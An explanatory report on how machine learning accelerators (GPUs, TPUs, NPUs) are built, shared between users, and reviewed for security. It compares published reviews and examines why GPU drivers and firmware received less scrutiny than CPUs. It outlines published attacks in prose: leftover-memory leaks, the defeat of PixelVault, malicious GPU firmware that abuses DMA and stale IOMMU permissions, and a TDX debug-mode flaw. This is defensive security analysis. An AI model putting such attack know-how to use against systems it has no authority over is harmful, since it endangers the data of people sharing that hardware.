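# Unreviewed security risks in machine learning hardware and drivers

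## The accelerator stack and who shares it

A machine learning accelerator is a chip built for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for drawing images. Others include Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) and the neural processing units (NPUs) in phones and laptops. Almost all large language models train and run on such chips. Anyone who wants to keep a model's weights or its users' input secret therefore has to trust the chip, the driver that operates it, and a good deal of vendor software that runs inside the chip, where the operating system cannot inspect it.

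In January 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits published *LeftoverLocals*, a disclosure about one type of GPU memory. It also claims more broadly that many parts of the machine learning stack "have unknown security risks and have not been rigorously reviewed by security experts". The accelerator stack is everything between a machine learning program and the arithmetic: libraries, runtime, driver, firmware, chip, memory and the links between chips. To answer a prompt, a language model uses nearly all of this stack once for every word or part of a word in its reply.

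### From the prompt to the driver

When a server with NVIDIA GPUs runs a language model for many customers, each prompt arrives over the network at a serving program, an ordinary process on the CPU. This program holds the prompt and the reply in plain text, and often the keys that decrypt the network traffic. It turns the text into numbers and passes them to a framework such as PyTorch, an open-source library in which researchers describe a model as a series of operations on matrices.

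The framework calls a mathematics library to do the heavy multiplication. On NVIDIA hardware this is usually cuBLAS, which NVIDIA ships as compiled code. The library contains GPU programs, the functions that run on the GPU. (Programmers call them "kernels", but this report uses that word only for the core of an operating system.) One pass through a neural network launches many GPU programs. *GPUReplay* (2021), a study of phone GPUs, counted 45 jobs for one run of AlexNet, an old and small image classifier.

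Each launch goes through the runtime and the user-mode driver, which run in the same process as the serving program and have the same privileges. NVIDIA keeps this part closed-source. In *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026) recovered its output by modifying the open-source part of the driver to freeze the process at each submission. The user-mode driver translates the request into hardware commands and writes them into a buffer. It then adds the buffer's address and length to a queue and writes an identifier to the "doorbell", a GPU register mapped into the process's address space. An engine on the GPU fetches the queue entry, reads the commands and passes them to the units that compute or copy.

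When a program submits work directly to the accelerator, the operating system takes no part. This saves time, but it also means that the operating system does not check each request. The protections that separate one user's work from another's must therefore be in place before the program writes to the doorbell, the register used to signal that new work is waiting.

The kernel-mode driver runs inside the operating system's kernel with full privileges. It allocates GPU memory, switches between processes and limits what each can reach. The user-mode driver makes system calls to it for operations that need those privileges, such as mapping memory. NVIDIA opened the source of its kernel-mode driver in 2022, but according to Yan and colleagues, most of the logic that handles requests from CUDA, NVIDIA's programming interface, remains in closed-source code. The proportions on phones were similar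 in 2021. For Arm's Mali GPUs, *GPUReplay* reported 45,000 lines of driver source beneath a runtime with 48 megabytes of executable code.

### Page tables, direct memory access and the IOMMU

A program on a GPU uses virtual addresses, which the GPU's memory management unit translates into physical locations by looking them up in a page table. The program cannot address memory that its table does not list. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes the arrangement on NVIDIA chips. Each process has its own address space and its own page tables, which form a tree of four or five levels and are stored in the GPU's memory. An entry gives the location of a page (4 kilobytes, 64 kilobytes or 2 megabytes) and has flags that show whether the page is read-only, whether it is privileged, and whether it is in the GPU's memory or the CPU's. Isolation, the guarantee that one user's program cannot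 read or change another's data, depends largely on the contents of these tables and the hardware that reads them.

Direct memory access (DMA) lets a device read and write the computer's main memory without the CPU copying each byte. A GPU uses it to fetch commands, load weights and return results. DMA does not go through the page tables that restrict programs on the CPU, so an unrestricted device could reach all of main memory. The IOMMU, a piece of hardware between devices and main memory, limits each device to the pages that the operating system allows it to use. It does not check the data that a GPU writes to those pages.

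Data also moves between the two memories without the programmer requesting it. With NVIDIA's unified memory, the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses, and the driver moves a page to whichever processor uses it. When the GPU's memory fills up, the driver evicts the least recently used pages to main memory. A program's data can therefore be in main memory even though the program last used it on the GPU.

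### Inside the device

The kernel-mode driver shares control of the chip with firmware that runs on several small processors inside modern GPUs. The vendor supplies this firmware, and the operating system cannot see it. On NVIDIA's chips the main one of these processors is the GPU System Processor, which initialises the device and manages its resources. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) intercepted the traffic between it and the driver and decoded 1,588 types of command on that one internal interface. NVIDIA signs this firmware, keeps its source closed and usually ships it with the driver. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, which covers chips up to the Ampere generation, these processors have DMA engines that can reach both main memory and the GPU's memory, and firmware at the highest privilege level can access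 nearly everything on the chip. Linux kernel documentation also describes a separate security processor on newer chips, which starts before any other firmware may run.

Compute units do the arithmetic. Each is a cluster of simple cores with some memory of its own. NVIDIA's H100 has 132 of them and the later B200 has 148, according to How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About GPUs*. Phones have far fewer; Trail of Bits lists eight for Qualcomm's Adreno 740.

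Local memory is a small, fast store inside each compute unit, typically 16 to 64 kilobytes. It works like a cache, except that the program has to copy in the values that the cores will need repeatedly. Device memory is the large store that all compute units share, 80 gigabytes on the H100s that Gu and colleagues used. Gaming and workstation cards use GDDR, memory chips soldered around the processor. Most server cards for machine learning use HBM, stacks of memory chips inside the processor's own package, which are faster than GDDR and cost more. A cache that serves the whole chip sits between local and device memory.

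How a language model uses these memories depends on the sizes of its matrices. Trail of Bits ran a model with seven billion parameters and about 33 layers. In its last layer, the GPU multiplies a weight matrix of about 128 megabytes by an input of about 4 kilobytes. The matrix has to stay in device memory, while the input, which the earlier layers have computed from the customer's text, fits entirely in local memory. For larger inputs, the GPU cuts both matrices into tiles and loads one pair at a time into local memory. Gu and colleagues note that code and data must be unencrypted in device memory for the GPU to work on them, even if they were encrypted on the way there.

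When the GPU finishes, it writes an agreed value to an agreed address, and the waiting process reads it and continues. The result returns to main memory by DMA. The serving program then picks the next piece of text, and the cycle repeats.

### The links and the rest of the server

The CPU and GPU usually communicate over PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards. GPUs in the same server exchange data over faster links such as NVIDIA's NVLink, because a large model does not fit on one chip and its intermediate values must pass between chips at every step. Some newer machines also use such a link between the CPU and GPU. freeCodeCamp's *The Evolution of NVIDIA Blackwell GPU Memory Architecture* gives its speed as up to about 900 gigabytes per second, compared with about 128 in each direction for sixth-generation PCIe.

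The host also controls the card through PCIe. The GPU's registers and memory appear to the CPU as ranges of addresses, and a host administrator can normally read and change both. On an H100, the main window onto the registers spans 16 megabytes, and Gu and colleagues found no public documentation of what each register does.

The server also has a baseboard management controller, a small processor on its main board with its own memory and usually its own network connection. Staff can use it to restart the machine or update firmware while the operating system is off. The controller does not handle prompts, but it provides a way to reach a GPU's configuration without going through the operating system.

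| Layer (NVIDIA server) | Who writes it | Privilege | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving program, framework | The operator, open-source projects | Ordinary process | Prompts and replies in plain text, network keys, weights while loading |
| Mathematics library, runtime, user-mode driver | NVIDIA, mostly closed | Same process | GPU programs, commands, the addresses of weights and inputs |
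| Kernel-mode driver | NVIDIA, open source | Full privileges of the operating system | The record of which process may reach which memory |
| Firmware processors | NVIDIA, closed | Several levels, outside the operating system | Device settings, the driver's commands |
| Compute units, local and device memory | NVIDIA designs the chip; GPU programs come from libraries and users | Lowest, for GPU programs | Weights, numbers computed from prompts, page tables |
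| Management controller | The server's maker or a firmware supplier | Independent of the operating system | Administrators' credentials, firmware settings |

### TPUs and other custom chips

A TPU has the same basic layout but a narrower purpose. Its core is a grid of multiply-and-add units, 256 by 256 in recent versions. Each unit passes its result directly to the next, so the grid needs no memory access during a matrix multiplication. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes two queues between the host and the TPU. The host streams data into one and reads results from the other. Between those steps, the TPU keeps weights and data in HBM, as a server GPU does. TPUs connect to one another over Google's own links.

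Their narrower purpose makes these chips simpler than GPUs in some ways, mainly because they do not have to serve games, video and scientific software. They still need a compiler, a driver, firmware and DMA, but these come from another company, so only the general points of what has been learned about NVIDIA's versions apply. NPUs in phones also differ in that they share a chip with the CPU and, like the GPUs in the same phones, generally use the CPU's main memory instead of having their own.

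### Ways of sharing an accelerator

Accelerators are expensive, and a single job often leaves one partly idle, so operators have reason to put several users on the same chip. Time-slicing, in which programs take turns, separates those users the least. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* explains how an administrator of Kubernetes, a system that distributes containers over many machines, can declare several "replicas" of one GPU and hand them out separately. It warns that the replicas have no memory or fault isolation from one another. AWS's *Use time-slicing with NVIDIA GPUs on Amazon EKS* gives a similar warning.

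This probably should not be taken literally to mean that any user can read any other's data. According to Lin and colleagues, processes that take turns on an NVIDIA GPU still have separate page tables, so one container's program cannot simply address another's memory. But time-slicing lacks a hardware boundary between replicas. No replica has a reserved share of memory, and a fault in one can disrupt others. NVIDIA also offers a service that lets GPU programs from several users run at the same time on different parts of the chip.

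A container packages a program with the files it needs but does not itself divide a GPU. It may have a whole GPU, take turns on a shared one, or have a fixed part of one. In each case, all containers on a machine use the same operating-system kernel and therefore the same kernel-mode driver.

Virtual machines provide more separation, since each has its own operating system and its own copy of the driver. The hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines) can give each one a virtual GPU, which appears to be an ordinary GPU. An administrator assigns virtual GPUs through the hypervisor's management tool, according to an NVIDIA technical brief. The virtual GPUs may take turns using the hardware, or each may use a fixed part of it.

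NVIDIA calls such fixed partitioning Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG. It divides one chip into as many as seven instances, and NVIDIA states that each has its own path through the memory system, including separate cache banks, memory controllers and address lines. NVIDIA introduced MIG with the Ampere generation and now advertises it for the Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. The instances still share one piece of silicon and one power supply.

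When a customer rents a whole machine, nobody else uses its hardware at the same time. The hypervisor passes the physical GPU through to a single virtual machine, or the customer rents the bare server. Customers use the same hardware only one after another. According to Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family*, Google rents its Ironwood TPUs only in this form, and every virtual machine takes a full host with four chips. In 2024 Trail of Bits thought it unlikely that the large clouds split one GPU loosely between customers, but could not confirm this because the providers disclose so little about their systems.

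Customers of a hosted language model also share an accelerator. Servers commonly process many prompts together in one batch, inside one process and under one page table, so only the serving program's own bookkeeping keeps the conversations separate. On phones and laptops, every application uses the same GPU.

### Where an attacker can start

Each of these arrangements admits some attackers and excludes others. It helps to sort them by where they stand at the outset.

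A co-tenant is another user or process on the same accelerator or machine. To try to reach other tenants' data, it needs only permission to run GPU programs, which a paying customer has by design. Page tables and hardware partitions are meant to block that access.

A single-user machine has no other tenants, but it may still run untrusted code, such as an application, a plug-in, or a program bundled with a downloaded model. This code starts with the rights of an ordinary program. To gain control of the rest of the computer, an attacker would naturally target the kernel-mode driver, because it accepts requests from ordinary programs and runs with full privileges.

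The operator of the host has far more access than an ordinary user. Gu and colleagues assume an adversary who may control the boot firmware, the operating system and the hypervisor, flash new firmware onto the GPU, and move the card from one virtual machine to another. The ordinary separation between users is no defence against this adversary, because the operator configures it. Confidential computing attempts to provide a defence by running code so that even the operator cannot read or alter it.

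A supplier of any part of the stack, whether a library, a driver, firmware, a chip or the server itself, can plant a weakness before the customer first switches the machine on. A vendor's signature on firmware shows where it came from, but offers no protection if the attacker is the vendor or someone who has stolen the vendor's key.

The last type of attacker has physical access and could be a technician, a thief or a visitor to the data centre. They can remove a card or attach instruments to the connections between CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues include interception on those connections among the threats that NVIDIA's confidential computing must withstand. They exclude opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside, which is difficult and very likely to destroy the chip.

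## What counts as a security review, and which accelerators have had one

In January 2024, Trail of Bits wrote that many parts of the machine learning stack "have not been rigorously reviewed by security experts". That could still be true if experts had reviewed some parts rigorously and others less thoroughly. The claim also doesn't distinguish parts that were never reviewed from parts whose reviews a company kept private, and an outside firm would have trouble telling the two apart.

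In its disclosure, Trail of Bits said it knew of no common specification for how GPUs must handle sensitive data, and of no portable test suite that could detect even simple memory leaks. The closest it found was a passage in the specification of Vulkan, a programming interface that many GPU makers support. That passage requires GPU makers to follow the operating system's rules on which processes can see another's memory. Without a common specification, a reviewer has little to measure a GPU against. Trail of Bits therefore called for a detailed threat model and a study of where in the stack to enforce security, as well as more testing and auditing.

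### What a review establishes

A security review is a planned examination of a system by qualified people, against a stated threat model, with recorded scope and findings. The threat model describes what needs protection, who might attack it, and what those attackers can do. The recorded scope lets readers distinguish the parts that reviewers examined and found sound from the parts they did not examine, but most published security work on accelerators does not record its scope.

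Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-6016, February 2025* (2025) is a bug report that lists three flaws in a management controller on AMD's MI300X, a server accelerator. One of them lets an attacker who already has privileges crash the controller's services with malformed commands. The bulletin shows that the flaws existed and that the companies were dealing with them, but it doesn't show whether somebody reviewed the whole controller or found the three bugs by chance.

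An academic attack paper shows that a technique works on particular devices, usually in enough detail for others to repeat it. A negative result on one device doesn't rule out the vulnerability in others from the same vendor. Trail of Bits found no LeftoverLocals leak on the Imagination device it tested, but Google later found the leak on some Imagination GPUs.

Bug bounties and hacking contests pay outsiders to find flaws. They show that a vendor is willing to hear about problems, and a successful entry proves that a skilled attacker could get in. But participants choose their own targets and have good reason to avoid parts that are tedious or expensive to study. If nobody claims a reward for a server GPU's firmware, the firmware may be sound, or participants may not have had a server GPU to test.

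Certification has a defined but often narrow scope. NVIDIA's H100 holds a Level 2 validation under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* by Corsec, the consultancy that helped NVIDIA obtain it. The certificate is good evidence that the module's cryptography meets fixed requirements, but not that the kernel-mode driver safely handles a hostile request from an ordinary program.

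A vendor's own testers can have better access than any outsider. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2023) on the DGX H100, a server built around H100 GPUs, credits 14 flaws to the company's Offensive Security Research team. But NVIDIA decides what the team examines and how much of that work to publish, and a list of repaired flaws leaves out whatever the team tested without finding a flaw or did not have time to test.

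### Google's reviews of AMD and Intel processors

Google's published reviews of two CPU features that support confidential computing for virtual machines give a usable standard of comparison. Google did not make the chips, but it wanted the features to work so that it could sell this protection to its customers.

*AMD Secure Processor for Confidential Computing* (Cohen, Forshaw and colleagues, 2022) reports a review of a small Arm processor inside AMD's server CPUs. The processor runs its own firmware, authenticates the machine's boot code and manages the keys for encrypted virtual machines. The reviewers came from Google Cloud Security and Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products. AMD gave them its source code and production chips for hardware tests. The collaboration took several months, according to *Security through collaboration* (Lagar-Cavilla and Cohen).

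The reviewers assumed a powerful attacker who controls the hypervisor, can send the firmware arbitrary commands, and can use a malicious PCIe device to make memory requests. They excluded attackers who can alter signals between the CPU and its memory or modify the chip. They read the design and the source code, and they fuzzed the firmware, which means feeding it large numbers of generated inputs to find failures. They also ran a public collection of cryptographic edge cases, once on a real chip and once on a copy of the code compiled for an ordinary processor, where memory errors are easier to catch.

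The reviewers found 19 issues, which Forshaw (2022) describes as ranging from misused cryptography to memory corruption in the firmware. One involved a 20-kilobyte buffer that the firmware did not clear between commands. A mismatch between two lengths caused some leftover bytes to be included in the calculation of an authentication code. The reviewers recovered a virtual machine's private memory one byte at a time by checking which candidate byte produced the code they had received. They used the same bug to extract part of one of the processor's identity keys.

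The report also describes attacks that failed. The team tried to undo a memory write by discarding the processor's cache, but the write survived. It also confirmed that the firmware and the CPU cannot interleave their updates to the table that records who owns each page of memory. Attack papers seldom have room for such results, but they save the next reviewer from repeating the work. Cohen and colleagues discussed the danger of Rowhammer, the flipping of memory bits by repeated access to neighbouring rows, but did not test the defences against it and left them to future research.

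*Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes the next review, which lasted nine months. The reviewers considered 81 potential attack vectors, confirmed ten security issues and proposed five further hardening changes. Intel supplied private design documents and the source code of the main TDX module and its loaders. Intel and the reviewers shared an issue tracker and held regular technical meetings. The worst bug was in a signed Intel program that runs with special privileges while it sets up TDX. The program mishandled interrupts as it gave up those privileges, so untrusted code could run with them and compromise every protected virtual machine on the computer. SecurityWeek reported that only two of the ten issues were memory-safety errors and that logic errors were the most common kind. A search limited to memory corruption would probably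 have missed most of the issues.

Even this review did not cover the hardware itself. Intel did not provide the hardware design, the microcode (the low-level instructions inside the CPU) or a test machine. It provided one critical component, which checks that the platform's settings are safe, only in encrypted form. Aktas and colleagues acknowledge that some of their conclusions therefore rest on trust. Intel later published the source code they had reviewed (Google Project Zero, 2023).

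Intel fixed the implementation flaws before the processors went on sale, so the flaws received no CVE numbers, the public identifiers for known vulnerabilities. If Google and Intel had not published the report, a search of vulnerability databases would have shown no sign of their nine months of work. Any accelerator could have had a similar unpublished review, so the lack of a public report is weak evidence that no review took place.

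### What reviewers have examined on accelerators

The closest public counterpart concerns phones. Google (2024) described a joint project between its Android Red Team, which attacks Android to find weaknesses, and Arm, which designs the Mali GPU. The team examined the kernel-mode driver and the firmware with help from Arm's security engineers. It built a way to fuzz the driver at scale in the cloud without physical phones, and it also tested real Pixel phones.

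The reviewers found two memory flaws in the driver, both in a function that Google's Pixel team had added to Arm's code. They examined the firmware using fuzzing, manual analysis and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that code has a stated property. There they found a buffer overflow that an attacker could reach only under very specific conditions. They used it to gain limited control of the GPU's firmware, and from there gained higher privileges in the operating system's kernel. Arm released a fix, and Google wrote nine tests that phone makers can use to check their software for missing Mali patches.

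This was a real review of an accelerator, and it covered firmware, which outsiders find hardest to inspect. But the public account, a blog post, is much less detailed than the AMD and Intel reports. It names three flaws and doesn't give a full list of findings, say how many days of work the review took or list what the team left out. Phone makers also modify Arm's driver, and the two Pixel flaws show that finding no flaws in Arm's version would not mean theirs had none. Google's *Further Hardening Android GPUs* (2025) describes a second effort with Arm, to reduce how much of the driver an attacker can reach. Google reasoned that making a bug unreachable is often faster than finding and fixing it.

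The most substantial outside report on data-centre chips covers Private AI Compute, a Google service that sends requests from phones to models running on TPUs. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) describes 100 person-days of work by ten consultants from NCC Group, a security firm Google hired. They spent 21 of those days on the architecture of the whole system, with the hardened TPU platform in scope. They spent another 64 examining selected components in detail: the encrypted sessions between phone and server, the front-end server, a relay that hides users' network addresses, a log of approved software, and some configuration. They spent the remaining 15 writing and checking the public report.

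NCC Group reported 11 findings. It rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational, and none was a flaw in the TPU. Two of the medium-risk findings would let an attacker exhaust a program's resources. The third involved matching the timing of requests to identify users. The review did not cover the AMD technology that isolates the service's other servers. Google had reviewed much of that technology itself in 2022.

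Anderson and colleagues' discussion of the chip is mainly an argument that whoever designs and builds the hardware could always add a hidden way to extract data, because practical AI inference has to run on unencrypted data. Users therefore have to trust Google as a company, even if the system protects them well against a rogue employee. Google states that from the Trillium generation onwards, the TPU nodes for this service run only attested workloads, block administrator access, and resist physical extraction of data. Reviewing the architecture can show whether this design makes sense, but not whether the TPU's firmware implements it correctly.

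Meta has also had outside reviewers look at an AI service. NCC Group's *Reports* lists a 2025 report on the feature that summarises WhatsApp messages, but the listing doesn't show whether the review covered the accelerators. NCC Group's *Security Risks of AI Hardware for Personal and Edge Computing Devices* is a threat-modelling study of a whole class of hardware, done for Google in April and May 2024. Such a study is useful preparation for a security review but doesn't replace one.

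NVIDIA's server GPUs have had plenty of attention, but the public work is piecemeal. NVIDIA publishes security bulletins and holds the H100 certificate. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State analysed NVIDIA's confidential computing without the GPU firmware's source code. Their study has an explicit threat model and is closer to an independent review than the bulletins are.

| Examination | Who did it, with what access | Coverage | What is public |
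|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Secure Processor, 2022 | Google, with AMD's source code and production chips | Firmware, cryptography, some hardware tests | Detailed report, 19 issues |
| Intel TDX, 2023 | Google, with source code and private documents but no test machine | Main module and loaders, without microcode or chip design | Detailed report, 10 issues |
| Arm Mali, 2024 | Google and Arm, with help from the Pixel team | Kernel-mode driver and firmware | Blog post naming three flaws |
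| Private AI Compute, 2025 | NCC Group, with Google's documents and staff | The service in detail, the TPU platform in architecture only | Summary report, 11 findings |
| NVIDIA DGX H100, 2023 | NVIDIA's own team | Chosen by NVIDIA | Bulletin crediting 14 flaws to the team |

Researchers have paid less attention to newer designs. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) surveyed published methods for checking AI chips. It found that most work had gone into GPUs and little into TPUs, and that chips built specifically for language models, such as those from Groq and SambaNova, were still unexplored. It also found no standard platform for testing accelerator security, which suggests that the gap Trail of Bits described in 2024 remained in 2025.

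Their survey mentions Amazon's Trainium but doesn't describe any review of it, which is too little to tell whether it has had one. There is no firm basis for judging Microsoft's Maia, Meta's MTIA or Chinese accelerators such as Huawei's Ascend either. Amazon, Microsoft and Meta run their chips in their own data centres, so each could commission a thorough review and act on the findings without having any reason to show the report to anyone else.

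### The S.A.F.E. programme

Large cloud companies had been requiring private reviews for some time. IOActive (2023), a security firm that sells such reviews, published an account by a former chief security officer of Microsoft's Cloud and AI Security group. He says Microsoft's Azure cloud could buy and deploy a device only after the device and its firmware had passed a security assessment with a clean report. He lists GPUs among these devices, along with CPUs, storage drives and network cards. Microsoft used both its own assessors and outside firms.

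The arrangement scaled badly because every large customer could demand its own audit of the same product. Microsoft also noted that the assurance usually reached only the data-centre operator concerned. Microsoft, Google and the Open Compute Project, an industry body that develops shared designs and standards for data centres, set up the Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement programme, known as S.A.F.E. The revision history in Open Compute Project's *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* lists a first draft in 2021, version 1.0 in September 2023 and version 1.1 in October 2024.

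Under S.A.F.E., a device's vendor hires an approved reviewer. Every assessment starts from a threat model, according to NCC Group, which carries out such assessments. The reviewer then gives the vendor a confidential full report and a short, digitally signed one for publication. According to IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Assessments*, the short report includes the vendor, the device, a hash that identifies the exact firmware, and a severity score for each finding that remains after fixes and a retest. Customers can use the hash to check whether their device runs the reviewed firmware, which makes the short report more useful than a general statement that the product is secure.

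The most demanding level, Scope 3, concerns physical attacks. IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) describes it as covering sensitive parts of a chip, such as its security processor and stored secrets. Reviewers should measure what the chip leaks through power use and similar side effects, and try to disrupt it by injecting faults. Ideally they also read the chip's design code. Google's reviewers did not have the hardware design for their 2023 report on Intel TDX, so a full Scope 3 review would go further in that respect.

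A S.A.F.E. review has no pass mark. NCC Group stresses that it assures a buyer only that someone reviewed the product using a common method. But AMI, which makes server firmware, advertises itself as "OCP S.A.F.E Approved" after reviews of its start-up and management-controller firmware, and a hurried buyer might well mistake that for a grade. The programme also began without requirements for what a secure device should do. A companion standard from January 2026 supplies them for specific kinds of device, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture*.

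Open Compute Project's *OCP S.A.F.E. Program* lists GPUs and other accelerators among the devices that need this kind of assurance, but that does not show that any has gone through the program. Besides AMI's firmware, Caliptra is a well-documented case. It is an open design for a root of trust, the block in a chip that starts first and authenticates the firmware that follows. NCC Group found 26 vulnerabilities in Caliptra, which its developers addressed before publication. Chip makers can build Caliptra into a GPU, so the review is indirectly relevant to some accelerators, but a sound root of trust can still authenticate flawed GPU firmware. It is unclear whether any complete accelerator has a published S.A.F.E. report.

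### Private, partial and outdated reviews

Azure's private assessments complicate the claim. If assessors examined a GPU against a threat model and recorded what they covered, the GPU had a security review, even if the public can't read it. Azure could also refuse to buy a GPU because of the result. But the former security officer's account doesn't include the scope or method used for any particular GPU, so it doesn't show how rigorous the assessments were. Customers who rent the same model of GPU from another cloud also can't learn anything from Microsoft's unpublished report. S.A.F.E. only partly solves this problem, because only the vendor can submit the short report and may decide not to.

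The NCC Group report on Private AI Compute is public, independent and careful about its limits, but the TPU platform shared 21 days of architecture work with the rest of the system. A reader who notices both "TPU" and "100 person-days" could wrongly conclude that experts had spent months on the TPU. The report is good evidence about the service's encrypted sessions and front-end server, but for the chip, its driver and its firmware, it mostly identifies whom users have to trust.

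Firmware also changes after a review. When S.A.F.E. began, the Open Compute Project complained that buyers often commissioned a single review at the time of purchase, so flaws from later updates went undetected. Intel, for example, added features to TDX after the 2023 review, including the ability to move a running virtual machine to another computer. Google reviewed the new code with Intel in 2025, and *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) presents the results. CRN's *Intel*, a trade press article, reports five vulnerabilities and 35 less critical weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. One of the five allowed a malicious host to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode and read its entire decrypted state, even after the machine had proved to its owner that it was secure.

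Microsoft examined the same version of TDX in a separate project. Intel reports six confirmed vulnerabilities from that work, three of which broke TDX's main guarantee that a virtual machine's data stays confidential and intact. The two companies' counts may overlap. The 2023 report does not cover features that Intel added later. A GPU review would also become outdated, perhaps faster, since NVIDIA usually ships new firmware with its driver updates.

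### Which form of the claim is still true

The claim is false if it means that security experts have never reviewed accelerators. The Mali project is a counterexample for phones. The claim was probably already false for servers in January 2024, because Azure required devices to have a clean assessment before purchase. NVIDIA has its own offensive security team and sells to cloud companies that ask for evidence, so private reviews of its GPUs very likely exist. Only the people who hold those reviews can judge how thorough they are.

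A narrower version of the claim still holds in late 2026. For NVIDIA's server GPUs and Google's TPUs, the known public evidence does not amount to a rigorous review of the accelerator stack. NVIDIA's customers can read bulletins, a cryptographic certificate, and research by outsiders who lacked the firmware's source code. Google's customers can read an assessment that discusses the TPU at the architectural level. Neither group has a detailed account like those Google published for AMD's and Intel's processors, which describe what reviewers with source code examined, which attacks failed, and what the reviewers did not examine. A S.A.F.E. report on a current server GPU, matched by hash to the firmware in use, would begin to fill this gap for NVIDIA, but only for the parts in its scope and only until the next update.

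## Why accelerators were examined later than processors

Almost a decade before Google published its reviews of AMD and Intel processors, researchers knew that GPUs separated their users poorly. In *CUDA Leaks*, Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani (2013) used only standard CUDA instructions to recover data that other processes had left on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs. They pointed out that once a program copies its data to the GPU, the driver takes over the operating system's job of keeping processes apart. They wrote that experts usually review this isolation thoroughly in operating systems, but not in GPU drivers. In *A Survey of Techniques for Improving Security of GPUs*, Mittal, Abhinaya and colleagues (2018) wrote more cautiously that drivers "may not be as rigorously evaluated" as operating systems. Neither paper measured how much review the drivers had received, so both statements are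 informed opinion.

Five causes could explain the delay: the GPU's origins in graphics, rapid redesigns with little documentation, closed code, the cost of hardware and expertise, and buyers' preference for speed. Some have weakened since 2013, and the evidence is stronger for some causes than for others.

### Graphics on one person's machine

Early GPUs usually served one person at one computer. If a game could read what another program had left in the GPU's memory, both programs typically belonged to that person, so the leak did little harm. Trail of Bits uses this history to help explain the leak it disclosed in 2024. Speed was critical in graphics, and the security flaws people found there generally did not significantly affect applications.

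The images a GPU draws can contain private information. Mittal and colleagues describe an experiment that extracted credit card numbers and the contents of emails from data left in GPU memory. WebGL, a browser interface for 3D graphics, also lets code from any website send work to the GPU. Chrome's developers recognized this risk and added a separate process that checks each graphics call before it reaches the driver, but these checks did not cover CUDA.

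Customers also began sharing GPUs early. Amazon and SoftLayer were already renting them out by 2013, according to Di Pietro and colleagues. The single-user origins of GPUs therefore explain why the early designs had weak isolation, but not why so little public review followed once strangers were sharing the chips.

### Fast redesign and thin documentation

CPU makers publish volumes of documentation on their instruction sets, while NVIDIA provides "a few short tables", according to Trail of Bits. Trail of Bits blames the vague specifications on frequent, major changes to GPU hardware and programming models.

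The documentation that did exist mostly covered performance. Di Pietro and colleagues found that NVIDIA explained in detail how programs should access memory for the highest speed, but did not say whether released memory would be cleared. Without a written rule, a reviewer who finds old data in released memory can't easily show that the GPU is misbehaving. Mittal and colleagues add that the lack of official documentation leaves vendors free to change a design for speed at the expense of security.

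The problem persists in newer features. Gu and colleagues had to work out how NVIDIA's confidential computing operates partly from patents, whose broad legal wording was hard to interpret. An NVIDIA talk and the patents name different processors as the one that performs attestation, which produces a signed statement of what firmware a device is running. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved the function as the design evolved.

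AMD is a partial counterexample, because it publishes manuals for its GPU instruction sets, some in machine-readable form, and its GPUs still had the 2024 leak. An instruction manual defines what each instruction does, not whose data the chip must keep apart. A vendor can also give unpublished documents to a chosen reviewer, as Intel did for Google. Thin public documentation explains why outsiders struggled, but not why NVIDIA and a large customer have not published a similar joint review.

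### The warning of 2017

*Understanding The Security of Discrete GPUs* (Zhu, Kim and colleagues, 2017) examined PixelVault, an earlier proposal for keeping encryption keys safe on an NVIDIA GPU, and showed how badly a security design could fail under these conditions. PixelVault kept its master key in the GPU's registers, the small stores that hold the values a core is working on. A GPU program ran continuously to protect the key, even from an attacker with full control of the computer.

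This design depended on several assumptions about the GPU, and Zhu and colleagues refuted three of them:

- PixelVault's designers assumed that nobody could replace a running program's code once the chip had cached it. Undocumented controls on the GPU could clear that cache.
- They assumed that nobody could read the registers after the program ended. A modified debugger could, as long as another GPU program from the same process was still running.
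- They assumed that nobody could attach a debugger to a GPU program built without debugging support. Newer versions of CUDA allowed it.

The third assumption had been correct for CUDA 4.2, the version that PixelVault used, but NVIDIA added the debugging feature in version 5.0. The assumption had relied on a limit of the software that looked like a property of the chip. Zhu and colleagues saw this as a general problem, because a protection that hardware enforces in one generation may move into software that an attacker can bypass in the next. Even a correct review could then become outdated without anyone noticing.

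The researchers also used the GPU to attack its host computer. They assumed an attacker who could briefly load code into the operating system's kernel but afterward had only ordinary rights. In one attack, they altered NVIDIA's kernel-mode driver while it was running, so that an ordinary GPU program could later read and change any part of main memory. In the other, they replaced the firmware on one of the GPU's small processors. The new firmware waited for a signal and then used direct memory access to give an ordinary process higher privileges. They found no trace of this firmware in the CPU's or the GPU's memory.

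The IOMMU should have stopped both attacks, but in its strict mode, previously considered the most secure, it could keep using a cached permission after its entry was removed from the operating system's table. On a nearly idle machine, such a permission lasted more than a day. Heavier network traffic pushed it out of the cache, and streaming a video at higher resolution made the attack fail.

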